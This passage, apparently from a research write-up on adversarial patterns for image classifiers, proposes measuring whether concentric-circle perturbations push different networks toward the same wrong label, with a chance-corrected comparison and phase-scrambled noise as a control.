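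Label agreement between trained targets would be more useful for these patterns. The most common wrong label for photographs perturbed with concentric circles differed from network to network, so a pattern can fool two networks without making them give the same label. A test would compare the labels photograph by photograph and allow for how often each network gives each label. If one network labels 30% of the perturbed photographs "brain coral" and another labels 20% that way, they will agree on that label for 6% by chance. Agreement well above chance could still come from the photographs, so the test would also need phase-scrambled noise as a control.
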